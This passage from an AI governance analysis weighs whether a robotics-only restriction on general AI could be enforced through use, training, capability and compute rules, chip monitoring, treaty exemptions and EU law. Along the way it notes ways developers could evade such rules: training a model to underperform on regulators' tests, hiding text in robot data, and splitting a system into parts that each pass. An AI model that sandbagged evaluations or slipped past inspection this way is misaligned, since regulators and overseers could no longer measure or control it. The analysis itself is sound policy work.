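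Poorer countries could do badly, because many of them attract factories by offering low wages, which matter less when robots do the work. The federation expects companies to move some manufacturing back to high-wage countries and automate it there. Under a robots-only restriction, poorer countries would face this competition without the cheap AI tutors and medical advice that might otherwise have offset some of the loss.

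## Whether a robotics-only rule could be defined and enforced

Giving up most of the gains from general AI makes sense only if the robotics-only rule can be enforced, which requires wording that courts can apply and inspectors can check. The rule could restrict what AI is used for, how it is trained, or what it is able to do. Each version would be hard to apply to ordinary robots, and developers could evade it.

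### A use rule

A regulator could write, "No one may run a general-purpose AI model except to control a machine that moves or handles physical objects." Governments have defined technologies by purpose before. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, discuss a protocol that prohibits laser weapons designed to blind people. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the most advanced AI, and they consider defining a ban by purpose too weak for their draft treaty. The protocol doesn't stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident.

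A robotics-only rule would be hard to apply to care robots. A robot that helps an old man out of bed has to ask him where he feels pain, and talking to him while he dresses is part of good care. But the same model could also write to his landlord or explain his tax return if he asked. If the law allowed only speech that the physical task requires, courts would have to decide whether that includes small talk.

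A company could easily evade the rule by putting a chatbot on a tablet with motorised wheels, or by having a robot arm type at a keyboard, a physical task that produces office work. It could also ignore the rule in private, because the general model would still exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, and Scher and colleagues don't think governments could stop people from using them.

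### A training rule

A training rule might read, "No one may train a model on anything except recordings of physical activity and brief descriptions of that activity." A laboratory robot would be a hard case for this rule because it has to read labels, follow written protocols and know which chemicals must not mix. A protocol is a brief description of physical activity, so the rule seems to allow it. But a million protocols would teach a model a lot of chemistry and biology, the knowledge that supporters of the restriction most want to keep out.

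The meaning of "physical activity" is just as unclear. In *Gravis*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a video model from random weights and then turned it into a world-action model. In the first stage, 81% of the video was general internet footage, filtered for continuous, real-world motion. Some clips had sound, though the finished robot policy drops the audio part. The model received its text through T5Gemma, an existing language model. The second stage used about 370,000 hours of physical recordings, but only 22,000 of those hours came from robots.

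A strict training rule would prohibit Gravis, and a looser one would allow training on much of the video people upload. The looser rule would still permit capable robots. Gravis completed 62.5% of the tasks on a simulated benchmark, compared with 46.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Limiting each model to recordings of its own job would hurt performance much more. Epoch AI describes a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, in which a broadly pretrained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task.

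The likely evasion is to film text. A camera on a programmer's head records physical activity, along with a screen full of code. Developers could also put long passages of reasoning into the "descriptions". Inspectors could look for this by sampling the data. If a fraction $f$ of the examples breaks the rule, the chance of missing all of them in $n$ random samples is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-f)^n$$

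If $f$ is 1%, inspectors who check 300 samples would find at least one violation 95% of the time. If $f$ is 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 samples for the same chance. But 0.01% of ten trillion tokens is only a billion, far less text than leading language models learn from. Sampling should therefore be fairly good at detecting hidden text in the amounts that matter, provided that inspectors see the real dataset and agree on what counts as a violation.

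### A capability rule

A capability rule might read: "No one may possess or supply a model that exceeds the permitted score on the regulator's tests of programming, research, persuasion and planning, including after further training." The last four words are necessary because a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. Robot training can also hide abilities without removing them. Formally, the rule would require

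$$\max_{\theta' :\; C(\theta \to \theta') \le B} S(\theta') \le s^{*}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights that the developer submits, $\theta'$ for any weights that someone could reach from them with at most $B$ FLOP of further training, $S$ for the test score and $s^{*}$ for the permitted maximum. $C$ is the compute that the further training takes.

Inspectors can try only some training methods, so they can prove that a model breaks the rule but not that it complies. The training budget $B$ is also hard to choose, since with enough training almost any large network could learn to program. Inspectors could address this by checking whether the robot model learns to program faster than a network of the same size with random weights.

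Developers could still split a general system into parts that each pass the regulator's tests, then connect them with ordinary software. The regulator would therefore have to test the whole system, including any search tools and remote models it can call.

Military drones are the hardest case. A drone has to plan a route around air defences, respond to surprises and perhaps mislead the enemy, so an air force would want some of the abilities that the tests are meant to exclude. The air force would also refuse to give the model's weights to foreign inspectors. Governments would probably exempt military systems, as the EU did in its AI Act, and Aguirre lists that exemption among the law's limits. Under a robots-only restriction, a military exemption could move the most capable general AI into defence ministries instead of preventing its development.

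### Limits on computing power

Since all three rules require difficult judgements about models, many proposals limit computation instead, which is easier to count. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early example. Aguirre's 2025 version has two limits. No model could use more than $10^{27}$ FLOP to produce an output, including the computation used to train it, and no system could run faster than $10^{20}$ FLOP per second. The second limit is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, chips that many AI companies use. Companies would also have to report models that used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP or ran faster than $10^{18}$ FLOP per second.

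Aguirre regards these figures as a starting point that governments could adjust. They already look high. No model had reached $10^{27}$ FLOP when he published them in March 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that July, used half as much. If compute has kept growing at its recent rate, companies may well have passed the limit since. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent an AGI powerful enough to cause serious harm unless the limit is quite low, so he also relies on liability and licensing.

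### A robot model's training compute

A compute limit doesn't distinguish between robots and chatbots, so it would work as a robots-only restriction only if useful robots needed much less compute than dangerous general systems. Gravis allows a rough check. Its video model has 8.2 billion parameters and went through 52,000 training updates, each with 2,048 clips of at most 100,000 tokens. With the same approximation as before, its training compute is

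$$C \approx 6ND \le 6 \times (8.2 \times 10^{9}) \times (52{,}000 \times 2{,}048 \times 100{,}000) \approx 5.2 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

*Hugging Carbon* (2026) applies the same formula to models that combine images and text. For language models, it gives a multiplier of 5 to 8, which here would mean between $4.4 \times 10^{23}$ and $7.0 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

Most clips were probably well below the maximum length. If the average was a fifth of that, the total would be about $10^{23}$ FLOP. But the estimate leaves out the later robot training and the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which is considerable for long clips. A reasonable guess is between $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP.

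Many robot models need less training compute. Zha and colleagues trained LAP-3B for about 50 hours on 64 Google chips, or about $10^{22}$ FLOP if the chips ran at top speed, not counting the vision-language model it started from. In data through mid-2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models for handling objects typically used about 1% as much compute as frontier models in other fields, even counting the models they started from. The largest amount of robot-specific training it found was about $10^{23}$ FLOP, for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5.

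A limit on frontier models would therefore hardly affect today's robots. Another reason, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), is that robot makers mostly use small vision-language models, which are already good enough for tasks like interpreting commands. Companies that steer robots with frontier models such as Astra would be more affected.

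Scher and colleagues propose much lower limits than Aguirre does. Their treaty would prohibit training above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above $10^{22}$. Models that existed before the treaty could receive up to $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training, about as much as GR00T-N1.5 used.

The table applies both proposals to new models, without exemptions. *EO-1* (2025) describes a robot model trained on five passes through 135 billion tokens, and the first row assumes three billion parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026) gives the figure for Qwen3-4B, a general language model about the size of those that robot makers often start from. The rows for 100 million hours use the illustrative frame rate and token count from the earlier estimate of robot training compute.

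| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot model with EO-1's data | $1.2 \times 10^{22}$ | Approval and monitoring | No report |
| Gravis's video model | About $5 \times 10^{23}$ | Approval and monitoring | No report |
| Qwen3-4B, a general language model | $8.6 \times 10^{23}$ | Approval and monitoring | No report |
| Robot model with 6 billion parameters and 100 million hours of video | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | Prohibited | Report |
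| Robot model with 62 billion parameters and the same video | $3.4 \times 10^{26}$ | Prohibited | Report |
| Grok 4, a general chatbot | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | Prohibited | Report |

Gravis and Qwen3-4B used similar amounts of compute, so no compute limit could reliably permit one and prohibit the other. A compute limit can stop the largest general systems, but a government that also wanted to stop small ones would need another test.

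Robot models are also growing. Kadam and Parsa put π0's pretraining data at about 10,000 hours, a small fraction of what Gravis used two years later. In Epoch AI's data, compute for leading manipulation models grew about 4.5-fold a year from 2018 to mid-2025. If robot-specific training kept growing that fast from $10^{23}$ FLOP, it would pass $10^{24}$ in early 2027 and $10^{27}$ in about 2031. These dates are very rough because the trend includes compute used to train the general models that robot models start from. Epoch AI thinks growth could speed up if robot data becomes less scarce, because many leading robot developers already have far more compute than they use for robots.

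Robots would then need an exemption from any strict limit, and inspectors would again have to decide which large models are really for robots.

### Checking what a data centre is training

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily locate data centres with 100,000 H100 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential type of machine, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced processors.

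The next step is to tell whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one. With current methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running does, so inspectors could replace the cables with ones that are fast enough for running a model but too slow for training. They could also measure power use, heat and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, or repeat part of a declared computation to see whether the results match.

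Most of these methods don't show what a model is learning. The calculations are much the same for words and for joint angles, so inspectors can't use a power meter to tell a robot model from a chatbot. They need the data and code. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a developer would have to submit both before any training run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run. Repeating parts of the run could then show whether the developer had used the declared data.

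Chips could eventually do some of this automatically. Aguirre describes security features that would reveal a chip's location, restrict which other chips it can connect to, or shut it down unless it receives regular permission. They could also produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute behind a model. He believes current chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues are more cautious, citing a 2024 estimate that features secure enough to withstand covert tampering by a government would take two to five years to develop. They knew of no significant progress since. Until such features exist, they would rely on inspectors with continuous access to the chips.

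Small general models would be much harder to detect. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete $10^{22}$ FLOP in a little over a week. At the same speed per chip, 100 H100s could train a model like Qwen3-4B in about 100 days. A state or company could probably do that in secret. So inspectors could plausibly enforce a ban on the most powerful general systems, but not on every general system. Supporters of a robotics-only rule can accept this if small models remain too weak to be very dangerous, which depends on how quickly training methods improve.

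Robots complicate inspection too. The draft requires monitoring of any chips at one site that together exceed the computing power of 16 H100s. A warehouse with 200 robots, each a tenth as powerful as an H100, would therefore need monitoring. Aguirre's speed limit applies to connected networks, so a million linked robots with the same hardware could also reach it. Lawmakers could fix this by counting robots separately unless their connections are fast enough for training.

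### Exemptions for specialised AI

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has two provisions meant to preserve specialised AI. The treaty's technical body could exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe, even above the $10^{24}$ limit, though the United States and China could each veto the body's decisions. A separate article permits research on particular applications, including "robotics for specific tasks", as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities.

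A robot that only welds car doors clearly fits, but GEN-1.5, which can learn an unfamiliar task from a single demonstration, might not. The draft also restricts research that greatly reduces the compute needed for general AI, and robot makers have strong reasons to develop methods that learn from little data. It restricts the design of more efficient AI chips too, and robots need those chips to run good models on board. So a treaty written to halt superintelligence could considerably slow progress in robotics despite its exemptions.

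In other ways, the draft is looser than a robots-only restriction. People could keep using existing chatbots, and companies could train new general models below the limit. Aguirre would also allow many kinds of tool AI. He endorses *A Narrow Path*, a proposal to move all frontier AI development into a single international organisation. These proposals all target the most powerful systems, and none would limit AI to physical work.

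EU law regulates general models and robots separately. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested treating a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. Gravis's video model would probably qualify, but a policy that outputs only movements probably wouldn't, however much compute was used to train it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk, and requires its developer to test it, secure it and report serious incidents.

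The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals with injuries caused by machines. It requires an outside body to assess safety functions that depend on self-evolving machine learning. It doesn't limit the programming or chemistry knowledge in a robot's model, so a robot under Astra's control could in principle comply with both laws.

The AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems, which can include AI that keeps a machine safe. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these rules, until August 2028 at the latest for AI in products such as machinery. In 2026 EU lawmakers negotiated the delay and whether machinery should mainly follow its own regulation. Neither question concerns a ban on general AI. The EU already has a legal definition that a robots-only restriction could borrow, but it uses that definition to decide who has extra duties. Companies would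 put far more pressure on a definition that decides what is illegal.

### Incentives to defect

Companies would gain a lot from breaking the rule, since general AI could do much of the world's paid intellectual work. States would also worry that a rival was secretly gaining an advantage. As a simple model, a state that thinks only of its own gains and losses will comply if

$$(1-q)\,G < q\,L$$

where $q$ is the chance that others detect a violation, $G$ is the gain from an undetected one and $L$ is the loss from punishment. If $q$ is 50%, the punishment has to cost more than the state would gain. If $q$ is 10%, it has to cost more than nine times as much.

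Aguirre argues that racing to build AGI is irrational even for the winner, because nobody could control the result. If governments believed this, $G$ would be small or negative. His argument is much weaker for the less powerful general systems that a robots-only restriction would also prohibit. A good coding assistant or a tool for planning military supplies benefits its owner, and states could develop modest versions without many chips. States would therefore have more reason to cheat on this restriction than on a ban on superintelligence alone, and they would be less likely to be caught.

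Military demand would make a robots-only rule harder to enforce. Armed forces want AI for intelligence analysis, hacking and planning, and the rule would ban these uses while still allowing drones. In *Engineering the future*, from Keep the Future Human, Aguirre suggests that governments instead fund secure software and AI with provable safety properties, such as a reliable off switch. These would help with defence, but an army that believed its rival had a general planning system would probably want one too.

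Arms control has worked despite such incentives, though never perfectly. Verification of START I, a nuclear arms treaty, included hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years, according to Scher and colleagues. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired weapons. Robots are useful to everyone, so access to chips for training them could be a reward for joining an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues propose a similar reward, under which only members could buy AI chips freely.

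### Public support

The public seems quite receptive to limits on the most advanced AI. Aguirre writes that overwhelming majorities want slower, more careful development and don't want AI smarter than people. Scher and colleagues cite a late-2025 statement in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The signatures show that some people care a lot, but they don't measure average opinion.

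This is only weak evidence of support for a robots-only restriction. A strict version would take away chatbots, translation and coding tools that people already use, whereas nobody yet has the superintelligence that a ban would prohibit. The popularity of Maciejewska's post about laundry and dishes suggests that many people would like AI to do their chores, but she also wanted it to do her taxes. Manual workers would have particular reason to object, because the rule would protect office jobs and leave theirs exposed to automation. A government could probably win support more easily for limiting the most powerful general systems and publicly funding useful robots.

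### Buying time with partial compliance

Supporters can reply that a rule with gaps may still delay the most dangerous systems. Large training runs are the easiest to detect, and states that cheated would have to work more slowly, with fewer chips. The delay depends on who joins. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

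Better training methods would also wear down any fixed compute limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If a system needs $C_0$ FLOP today and the limit is $K$, developers could build an equally capable one legally after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/K)}{\ln 3}\ \text{years}$$

For a system that used as much compute as Grok 4 and a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the delay $t$ is about 5.7 years. If restrictions on research halved the rate of improvement, the delay would be about 11 years. A single breakthrough could shorten either delay considerably. According to one estimate, the transformer alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold.

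Five to ten years would be valuable if researchers used the time to learn how to control general AI and governments used it to build better inspection systems. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but might not be enough. Partial rules can also be useful while verification improves. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and a 1974 treaty limited the size of those tests.

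The delay would be less useful if governments kept many chips and copies of general models, because any government could leave the agreement and catch up quickly. Scher and colleagues accept this risk so that people can keep using existing AI. Under a strict robots-only rule, governments wouldn't need chips for chatbots, so they could retire many chips and slow a sudden return to general AI. But they would have to keep enough chips to train robots, and that number will rise if robot models keep growing.
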